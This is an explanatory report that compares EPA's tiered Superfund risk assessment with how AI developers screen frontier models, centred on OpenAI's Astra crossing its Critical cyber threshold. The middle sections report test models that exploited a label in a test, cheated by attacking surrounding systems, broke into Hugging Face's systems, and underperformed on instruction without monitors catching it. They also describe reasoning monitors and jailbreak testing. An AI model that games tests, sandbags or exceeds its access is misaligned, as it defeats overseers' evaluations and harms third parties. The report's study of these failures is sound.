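Simple estimates can also agree well with measurements. For Casco Bay in Maine, analysts estimated how much nitrogen, mercury and other pollution reached the water from the air, partly by multiplying a deposition rate by the area of the bay. Their estimates compared favourably with monitoring between 1998 and 2000. A calculation that takes an afternoon can show whether such monitoring is worth starting. EPA says that monitoring can be prohibitively expensive and that at least three years of data are advisable.

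### Effort by tier

No published figures give a typical cost for each tier. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment to Inform Decision Making* (Hetes and Gallagher, 2014), a question-and-answer document for EPA managers, says that a probabilistic assessment generally takes more time, effort and resources than a point estimate, but gives no figures for staff hours or dollars. EPA's white paper sorts its case studies into groups by effort, and these correspond roughly to the three tiers.

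| Tier | Effort, as EPA describes it | A dated example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited time for a simple sensitivity analysis, which agency staff can do themselves | Hudson, first point estimates: 8 months from the start of the reassessment |
| 2 | More time, specialized expertise and further analysis of the input data; possibly peer review | Hudson, simulation: 13 months from the published plan to the first results, and 28 months to the final assessment |
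| 3 | The most time and resources, with wide differences between methods | Treated wood: 26 months from the advisory panel's recommendation to the review of a draft, and about 4 years to the final report |

The dates are a poor measure of how much time each tier adds. The 28 months on the Hudson also covered new point estimates, public comments and peer review, and the assessment depended on fish forecasts that EPA published only in May 1999. The treated wood project included building a new model. A small site with an existing spreadsheet could need far less time.

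Computing is now a minor expense, since an ordinary laptop can calculate the risk equation 720,000 times in seconds or minutes. In 2000, EPA decided not to rerun the Hudson simulation with the new fish forecasts, partly because of the "extensive level of effort required" and partly because the peer reviewers had recommended no changes to the most important inputs. EPA doesn't explain what the effort would have involved, but checking and documenting 72 sets of results would probably have taken much longer than producing them.

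Fitting the distributions takes work even when the data exist. To estimate how long people fish on the Hudson, EPA needed to know when they would stop, but the New York angler survey didn't include that question. The agency inferred the answer by comparing the number of anglers at different ages who had started at the same age. Suppose that, among anglers who had started at age 10, the survey found 100 aged 30 and 76 aged 40. EPA would then estimate a 24% chance that a 30-year-old in that group would stop within ten years.

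Sometimes the older group was larger, which would imply a negative chance of stopping, so EPA adjusted the counts to make the chance zero. It also corrected for people who hadn't answered the survey. Then it used census data on moves into five counties to estimate how many residents leave each year, and assumed that people stop fishing the river regularly when they move away. This work produced a distribution for a single input, with a median of 12 years and a 95th percentile of 40, and required no new fieldwork.

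The calculation also improved the point estimate. EPA's standard values were 9 and 30 years, and local data raised the high-end figure by a third, much as the survey of workers did in the refuge example. A team could do this part of the work without simulating the risk.

Advanced methods also need experts' time. For a study of deaths from fine particles in the air, EPA's contractors interviewed 12 experts about the effect of a small reduction in pollution, and held workshops before and after the interviews. According to the white paper, planning, finding experts and arranging meetings take significantly more time with this method than with other advanced techniques. More computing power would do little to shorten this work.

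Some of these costs fall with repetition. The pesticide office can apply its dietary model to one chemical after another, and Hetes and Gallagher expect standard methods to reduce future costs greatly. Superfund could likewise reuse distributions for body weight or drinking water across sites, but site conditions and local habits would still need separate work. EPA also notes that a simulation makes little sense if removing the contamination would cost less than the analysis. This may be the case when there are only a few truckloads of soil to remove.

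### Who pays for it

On the Hudson, two consulting firms carried out the assessment for EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers, and a third organized the peer review. General Electric paid its own consultants and lawyers to comment on the plan and propose other inputs. A contested simulation can therefore require work from two sets of experts, even when only one side produces the official result.

EPA's position differs when a responsible party carries out the assessment under an agreement or order. The 2001 guidance and the 2014 documents describe the tasks, and the table shows who would normally do most of the work on each.

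| Task | Government-funded site | Company-led site |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the workplan | EPA or its contractor | The company, with EPA review |
| Collecting data and fitting distributions | EPA or its contractor | The company |
| Checking the code and results | EPA, sometimes with outside specialists | EPA, using files from the company |
| Arranging peer review | EPA | EPA, if it wants a review |
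| Responding to rival simulations | EPA | EPA, with help from the company |
| Explaining the results at public meetings | EPA | EPA, often with the company |

EPA may not bear the final cost even at a government-funded site, because Superfund law allows it to recover its expenses from responsible parties. The public pays if there is no solvent responsible party.

When a company pays for a simulation in the hope of a smaller cleanup, EPA has to find staff to review the result. Hetes and Gallagher list the expertise to review an outside assessment among the resources a manager should consider. Residents who think a point estimate is too low are in a weaker position than the company, since few could afford to commission a simulation and they can't require EPA to run one.

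More analysis can also save effort at the review stage. EPA says the rigour of its two-dimensional analysis of *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite in drinking water, helped make the White House budget office's review of a new rule straightforward. But EPA also credits its signed agreement with an advisory committee of interested parties, so this case doesn't show how much the analysis contributed by itself.

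### The cost of waiting

Besides costing money, further analysis adds to people's risk if they remain exposed while analysts work. At the Hudson, the RME estimate was a risk of 140 in 100,000 from eating the fish for 40 years, an average of 3.5 in 100,000 per year. By a rough calculation, an angler at that level would have accumulated a risk of about 8 in 100,000 during the 28 months between the plan and the final assessment. That is most of the 10 in 100,000 lifetime risk that usually triggers a cleanup.

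This overstates how much the simulation itself harmed people's health. EPA would have spent much of that time on the point estimates and fish forecasts anyway, and PCB levels in fish don't drop to zero as soon as a cleanup starts. The calculation also assumes that people ate the fish despite the rules. New York had replaced the fishing ban with a "catch and release" rule in 1996 and still advised against eating any fish from the upper river.

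The evidence on whether anglers complied is mixed. Schweiger and colleagues reported that a conservation officer checked 1,437 anglers on the river over three years and issued nine tickets and three warnings for keeping fish, which is less than 1% of those checked. In surveys that EPA cites, more than 10% of Hudson anglers said they ate their catch. The two figures may describe different stretches of the river. An officer can also cite only people who have a fish with them at the time, and anglers who fear a fine may lie in a survey. The higher figure seems safer to plan around, which makes a long delay harder to justify.

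A manager could start cleanup sooner by deciding whether to act before deciding how much to clean up. At the Hudson, the 1991 estimate was enough to make the decision to act. EPA could have started on the worst areas while it refined its forecasts for the rest, as the parties did on the Housatonic.

### The comparison nobody has made

These cases can't show how often a higher tier changes a decision. The Hudson, the Housatonic and Portland Harbor are large, well-known sites, and EPA chose its 2014 examples to encourage wider use of the methods. The white paper would be unlikely to include a small site where a simulation wasted the budget, or an ordinary site where a quick simulation prevented an unnecessary cleanup.

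There is also no way to observe what EPA would have done on the Hudson without the simulation. The point estimate suggests that the agency would still have found a case for action, but it might have chosen a different remedy, or General Electric might have fought the decision harder.

The evidence includes no sites that stopped at Tier 1, although these matter most for judging whether the first screen is safe. EPA could fill part of this gap at modest cost. It could take a random sample of sites where the manager decided on no further action after a point estimate, run a basic simulation for each with existing data, and count how many have a 95th percentile risk above the level of concern. This would test whether the original inputs were cautious enough, but finding exposure routes that the first assessors overlooked would require new site visits.

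## Screening and escalation in current AI risk assessment

AI developers also begin with inexpensive tests and put more effort into the results that worry them. But their first tests measure what an AI model can do, whereas a Superfund point estimate is a probability of illness. Developers can also respond to a worrying score by adding safeguards without first estimating the risk more precisely.

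OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a useful case because its models crossed two danger thresholds for hacking in 2026, and the company published its reasoning each time.

### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to it: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a model at the "Critical" threshold opens a route with no ready precedent.

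In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days (flaws nobody knew about) of every severity in many hardened critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

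No single test measures these capabilities directly, so OpenAI relies on proxies. Before deployment, it runs a set of automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have the capability. OpenAI aims to use the strongest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

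The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which has three options:

- It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards.
- If the scores are below their indicative thresholds, it can conclude that the model has not crossed and recommend no further action.
- If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts, an outside evaluation or a laboratory study.

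A high score can lead to safeguards or to deeper evaluation. The group also considers how good the tests are, so the score alone doesn't determine the response.

OpenAI requires safeguards for High models before release, and for Critical models during development as well. It must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework gives examples of safeguards for High models but doesn't describe the Critical standard.

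OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for them. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Unlike the government official who decides whether the evidence is good enough at a Superfund site, the decision-maker at OpenAI runs or represents the company that wants to release the product.

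### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*, a safety document published with the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, rated the model very capable in cybersecurity but below the High threshold. In February 2026, its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

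Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful, describing GPT-5.3-Codex in a post as the first model that "hits 'high'" on the framework (Fortune, 2026). The difference matters when using the February date to chart the growth of AI hacking, because that date marks when OpenAI became unsure. The capability may have arrived earlier or later.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

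OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run, though the share varies widely between workloads. OpenAI already required monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its earlier High model, used tools in training or evaluation, and after 7 August it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If a possible breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

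The threshold wasn't the only reason for the new precautions. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in response, although Astra was not involved. It isn't possible to tell how much OpenAI would have slowed down over the Astra results alone.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had already started safeguards because the model might meet it, while the deeper evaluation continued. A Superfund manager with a borderline risk estimate would more often commission further analysis before acting. Starting safeguards first makes sense for a model that is already running inside the company and could do harm before testing is finished. If the model turns out to be below the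 threshold, the company loses some time and computing power.

### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the expert-led tests. In one, OpenAI staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and a goal. They supervised for safety and checked results but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had built a working attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on the core of a hardened operating system, Astra gained full control within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

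These results are much closer to the definition of Critical than a quiz score would be. Whether they meet it is still debatable, because the definition refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI describes these two attacks in detail. An outside company, Irregular, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

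The testers may have used different targets, amounts of computing or definitions of "hardened". A strict reader could say Astra was close to Critical but had not clearly reached it. OpenAI's choice was still the safer one, since OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on what a model might do with better tools or more time. Undefined words left the decision to judgement, as "close" and "clearly" do in the Superfund guidance.

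OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite its Critical status, but initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. In October, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the company released a second Critical model, with the protections built for Astra, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to developers, at half the price of its predecessor. In practice, the threshold determines which safeguards a model must have, and OpenAI can sell the model once it decides that those safeguards are good enough.

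In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. In late October 2026, Help Net Security was still describing the thresholds from the April 2025 version, so OpenAI had to work out what counted as adequate protection while it was waiting to release the model. That gave it an obvious reason to settle on a standard it could meet, although sensible rules may have been impossible to write much earlier, before anyone knew what such a model could do.

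### Known and novel biological threats

For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it could help a novice make a known threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering of a threat without human help. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 system card of September 2026 likewise separates non-novel from novel chemical and biological weapons. Both companies can therefore require strong protections against known weapons without claiming that a model can invent new ones.

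The table gives OpenAI's scores for Astra. In the four High tests, OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, so each score is an upper bound. For the Critical tests, the table shows either Astra's score or that of a version trained not to refuse, whichever is better.

| Test | Threshold tested | Indicative threshold | Score | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 63% | Yes |
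| Errors in published lab protocols | High | 54% | 45% | No |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | High | 80% | 90% | Yes |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | High | 36% | 63% | Yes |
| Packaging of a viral shell | Critical | 0.60 | 0.53 | No |
| Effects of protein mutations | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 | No |
| Coronavirus entry into cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 | No |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | Critical | 9.4 (lower is better) | 12.6 | No |

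OpenAI treated Astra as High because it crossed three of the first four thresholds, and as not Critical because it crossed none of the last four. OpenAI called the High rating precautionary and said laboratory studies of how much the model actually helps people might change it, so safeguards again came before the more expensive analysis.

Counting refusals as successes works like using a high-end input in a point estimate, and it can decide the result. Astra's raw score on the tacit knowledge test was 63%, equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, with another 16 questions refused. That is well below the threshold, but counting the refusals as correct puts the score above it. The adjustment seems fair here because Astra correctly answered 86% of the questions it did not refuse (38 of 44), which is also above the threshold.

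Astra's result on the one High test it failed is less clear than it looks in the table. Astra scored 45% on 108 questions. If the questions are treated as a random sample of possible questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 55%, which just includes the 54% threshold. The threshold is uncertain too, since it comes from the scores of 19 scientists. This didn't affect the rating, because three other tests supported High, but a model close to the threshold on every test would need a more careful comparison.

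The Critical thresholds are less firmly established, and OpenAI calls them preliminary. For three of the tests, it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says choosing a number was difficult. The tests also do not closely resemble weapon design. One concerns a virus that infects only bacteria, and another a well-studied human protein. All four scores fall below the thresholds, most by a wide margin. This is reassuring about the skills tested, but less so about skills the tests leave out.

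### Tests at their ceiling

A test stops being informative once it is saturated, meaning that every new model gets nearly everything right. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the two tests it had used to identify High cyber capability because its models had saturated them. Two of the four High biology tests were nearly saturated. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

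Some of that score may have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws nobody had reported, so memory evidently didn't account for all of its ability.

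METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has reached the same limit with a different measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Beyond that point, METR can't use these tests to distinguish a model that can manage two days' work from one that can manage two weeks' work.

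A saturated test can still serve as a first screen, since a perfect score correctly indicates that a model needs attention. But it can't distinguish a High model from a Critical one or measure how fast models are improving beyond the test's ceiling. For that, evaluators need expert-led tests like the ones on the browser and operating system, which take longer and cover fewer targets. Each replacement test also needs a new threshold, which makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

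Low scores can also mislead. In one biology test, models had to pick out which proteins in groups of five would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI found that some unfinished versions of its models had worked out that only one would, because the label of a setting in the test computer contained "single_true". Astra scored zero and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. OpenAI has retired the test.

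A model might also underperform on purpose during testing, a problem that doesn't arise when sampling contaminated soil. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, OpenAI's monitors failed to detect it. OpenAI doesn't report that Astra did this without being told, but it could not rely on its monitoring to rule this out. The Preparedness Framework suggests either finding a testing method that overcomes the problem or using a cautious upper bound on the model's true score.

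### Rules and outside checks

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also combines light and full assessments. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it run lighter tests, which may be automated, at points they choose, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing. They do a full assessment before putting a model on the European market.

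The full assessment has five elements for each risk they identify:

- gathering information that doesn't depend on the particular model, such as past incidents and expert opinion
- testing the model
- modelling how the harm could happen
- estimating how likely and how severe it would be
- monitoring the model after release

Unlike the Superfund tiers, which reserve simulation for borderline cases, the code doesn't limit the estimate of likelihood to such cases. It is also much less specific about the method. A company may give a probability distribution or a qualitative score such as "moderate".

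OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies this process, and a similar one under Californian law, to models it has released and in some cases to models it uses internally. When announcing the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's own thresholds therefore still largely determine how it handles those risks.

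By the end of 2026 OpenAI had added reviews that depend on how widely a model is available. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from closed research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers also produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI describes that level of rigour as an aspiration.

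Outsiders can check only part of this. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would work as "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. It expects to deepen the arrangement over time, but even with better access the assessors would not make the decision.

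OpenAI has also proposed thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed each of a series of capability levels, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

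Perplexity has no perfect score for models to reach, which may help with the ceiling problem. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity also measures general ability, so two models with the same figure could differ greatly in how much they would help someone attack a power grid.

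### From capability to probability of harm

The Astra documents show that test results led OpenAI to pause some work, monitor more closely and limit who could use the model. They also show that Astra can break into some well-defended software. They don't estimate the probability that Astra will cause severe harm, and the framework sets no numerical limit on that probability. OpenAI instead judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

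Estimating that probability would also require estimating how likely someone is to want to cause the harm, get past the safeguards, choose a vulnerable target and do enough damage before defenders respond. OpenAI has partly measured how well the safeguards work. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the set was deliberately difficult, and real attackers choose their own methods and can try again, so the other 8.5% is not the probability that an attack succeeds.

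The harm could also come from the model itself. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. In a correction to the system card six days after release, OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

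SaferAI, a French non-profit, has tried to fill in the missing steps. Its *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) is much closer to Tier 2 than anything in OpenAI's documents. It models nine kinds of cyberattack and divides each into stages using a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. The inputs are the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage from each successful attack. Human experts and language models acting as experts estimated how these inputs would change as AI systems scored higher on two hacking tests. A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. The results indicate that AI makes attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets.

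An invented example shows how such a model works and how much its result depends on the experts' estimates. Suppose that 100 groups each attack twice a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 150, the attacks per group to four a year and the success rate to 7.5%, the expected damage rises 4.5-fold to $45 million a year.

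Suppose each of those three increases has a lognormal error, with a 90% range from half to twice the estimate. The simulation then gives a 90% range of about $14 million to $150 million if the errors are independent, and $6 million to $360 million if the experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic about everything. Experts who read the same research may well share the same errors, and simulated experts based on one language model almost certainly would.

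*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of harms with less precise numbers. The method adapts techniques from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors work through a model's capabilities and other features, trace how each could lead to harm to society, and place the likelihood and severity of that harm in bands. A software tool combines the results into a report card. Assessors also record their evidence and assumptions, so a critic can see which assumption produced a high or low rating. The likelihoods are still mostly judgements, because there is no history of AI catastrophes to calculate a rate from.

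SaferAI's approach can draw on more data because cyberattacks happen every day, so analysts can compare at least the starting figures with past losses. That comparison is of little use for estimating the risk of an attack that disables a national power grid or kills thousands of people. SaferAI's risk model also has the ceiling problem, because it uses test scores to predict the effect of AI. Once AI models reach the top score, further improvement no longer changes the estimated risk, even if the real danger continues to grow.

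## Whether a tiered structure suits policy on AI catastrophe

SaferAI's simulation of cyberattacks shows that analysts can carry out something like a Tier 2 assessment for AI. A government that wanted to base policy on such work would need more than the method. EPA's tiers also depend on conditions that Superfund mostly meets:

- an agreed level of concern
- a first screen whose errors lean towards safety
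- an accepted model of how the hazard causes harm
- data for the model's inputs
- time to repeat the analysis before the decision
- a decision-maker independent of the party under assessment

AI meets few of these today, but some of the gaps would be much easier to close than others.

### How much risk is too much

Superfund managers may disagree about percentiles, but the regulation sets a range of acceptable cancer risk, so they don't have to renegotiate that range at each site.

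Legislators have mostly specified how severe an AI catastrophe must be to concern them, but not how probable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover risks that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that no widely agreed criteria exist for when a risk becomes intolerable. The companies haven't filled this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 0% on whether it states a risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity.

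The companies also base their thresholds on different things, so the same model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. In the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared, OpenAI based its cyber threshold on what a model can do, Google DeepMind based its on how much extra harm to expect, and Anthropic had none.

A government could borrow a risk limit from another industry. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists several. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits it lists range from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

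Even the loosest of these limits would be hard to use. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median "superforecaster" (someone with training in prediction) gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly 50 times the loosest limit for an accident with 1,000 deaths. AI as a whole would fail the screen even on this sceptical estimate, so a regulator could not use the limit to decide which AI models need more analysis.

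A usable threshold would have to apply to a particular decision, such as releasing one model, and specify which harms count. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit covering fewer scenarios should be stricter. For example, US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards of a rocket launch, and later replaced those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

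The baseline is harder to define. If companies count only the risk they add to what competitors' models already create, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

None of this requires new science, so a legislature could close most of the gap. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set the acceptable level of risk. They also think the difficulty of agreeing on it is a reason to start early, since companies already accept some unstated level of risk whenever they release a model.

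### Which way the first screen errs

A Superfund manager can stop at Tier 1 because the point estimate usually overstates the risk, whereas AI risk models may understate it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts, who suggested that many current methods in effect give lower bounds because analysts can model only some of the routes to harm.

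This reverses what a manager can conclude from an estimate. An underestimate that falls below the level of concern is no reason to stop the assessment, but one that falls above it is already enough reason to act. An estimate built from a handful of AI scenarios could therefore justify adding a safeguard but not removing one.

Koessler and colleagues propose a different first screen, the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers can forecast this figure before they start training. The screen will flag some harmless models, which is the safer kind of error, but it will miss a dangerous model that needed less computing. If developers learn to train more efficiently, a fixed threshold will miss more dangerous models each year.

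The risk also depends on how a company releases a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model the public can use through the developer's servers. The factor can be above 1 if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because users can then copy the model, retrain it and strip out its safety features. A screen that assumed the weights would stay private would understate the risk if they leaked.

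An assessor could make the screen more cautious by assuming that the safeguards fail, the weights leak and the model's real ability is at the top of the plausible range. This would work for known routes to harm, but it might flag nearly every advanced model, which would be acceptable only if the next step took little effort.

### Models and data

At the Hudson River site, General Electric and EPA argued about the inputs to the risk equation, but both accepted that risk depends on how much contaminated fish people eat and how potent the chemical is. AI analysts don't have an equation like that. According to Jackson and colleagues, analysts haven't agreed on which kind of model suits which risk, and when two groups model the same scenario differently, even comparing their results is hard.

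Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can anticipate every route from AI to extreme harm, so analysts have to simplify and study a subset of those routes.

Analysts also have to decide how the steps along a route are related. Most current models treat the steps as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 10% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 1 time in 100,000. If one underlying ability determines the outcome of all five, the attack succeeds 1 time in 10. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related, and analysts rarely have the data to check.

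Records are best for cybercrime, but even those are poor. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while victims reported only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. They describe the inputs to their own cyber model as illustrative guesses. They concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support any number.

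There is even less evidence about larger catastrophes. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues that analysts can establish a trend in deaths from terrorism but not in deaths from AI, because there have been too few. Any trend would also describe today's systems, not the future ones people worry about.

Because data on AI catastrophe are scarce, a higher tier may not give a better answer. Workshop participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building when evidence was sparse, since the results could look precise while depending heavily on guesses. After a worrying first estimate, several simple models with different assumptions might be more useful than one elaborate model. Even if their estimates of the damage differ, a regulator can still choose a safeguard if the same one reduces the damage most in every model.

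Experiments can also check one part of a model at a time. For example, researchers can give novices a hacking task with and without an AI system, and compare the difference in performance with the risk model's prediction. This is like taking more soil samples at the refuge, because it improves an important input without complicating the analysis. Such experiments will become more necessary as attackers adopt AI, because records of attacks made without it will run out.

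With enough trials and better incident records, analysts could probably narrow the gap for cybercrime. They can't do the same for extinction, because nobody can test a model of extinction against the outcome it is meant to prevent.

### Time and independence

EPA could spend a decade on the Hudson because the contamination changed slowly, but AI models change much faster. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after first warning that it might be Critical, so a two-year assessment would probably describe a model that the company had already replaced.

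Koessler and colleagues propose getting around this by doing the slow work in advance. A regulator sets an acceptable level of risk, and analysts work out what level of model capability would push the risk above it. The company then only has to test a new model's capabilities to know whether it needs stronger safeguards. EPA can set cleanup levels in much the same way.

The calculation will go out of date as attackers and defenders adapt. Workshop participants generally thought analysts should update their models after events such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, not only on fixed dates. They also worried that the field had too few people and too little money to keep up.

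Independent oversight would be easier to arrange. At a Superfund site, EPA makes the decision even if a company did the assessment, whereas an AI developer decides about its own product. Anterola and colleagues add that outsiders often can't check whether a model has crossed a threshold because the tests are private. They also say that a company with strict rules faces pressure to match a competitor's weaker ones.

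A numerical limit could make this conflict of interest worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company facing such a limit has a reason to produce low estimates, which would be hard to disprove because of the uncertainty. One remedy they discuss is to ask separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

Cautious estimates at each stage can compound into a large overestimate of the total risk. If five assessors each put a stage at 50% when the truth is 30%, the combined chance comes out at 3.1% instead of 0.24%, so somebody would still have to check the total.

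Workshop participants opposed letting the same organisation work for a developer and later audit it. Some wanted developers to build the basic risk model and outsiders to challenge it with their own information. A law could require this, along with something like EPA's workplan. The regulator would need staff who understand the models and would also face political pressure, but closing this institutional gap doesn't depend on solving the problem of prediction.

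### The argument over probabilities

Supporters of quantification don't claim that current estimates are reliable. Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them, and recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Supporters argue that a numerical limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Numbers in common units also let a regulator compare, say, spending on cyber defence with spending on biosecurity. Jackson and colleagues think that building a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence.

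Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue against basing policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. Car insurers can estimate the chance of an accident from past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can use thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has a theory of technology and government that would allow a similar inference for AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more and a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero, even after months of trying to persuade one another.

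A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare risks are accurate either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who makes the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare risks for a whole career without anyone being able to prove it.

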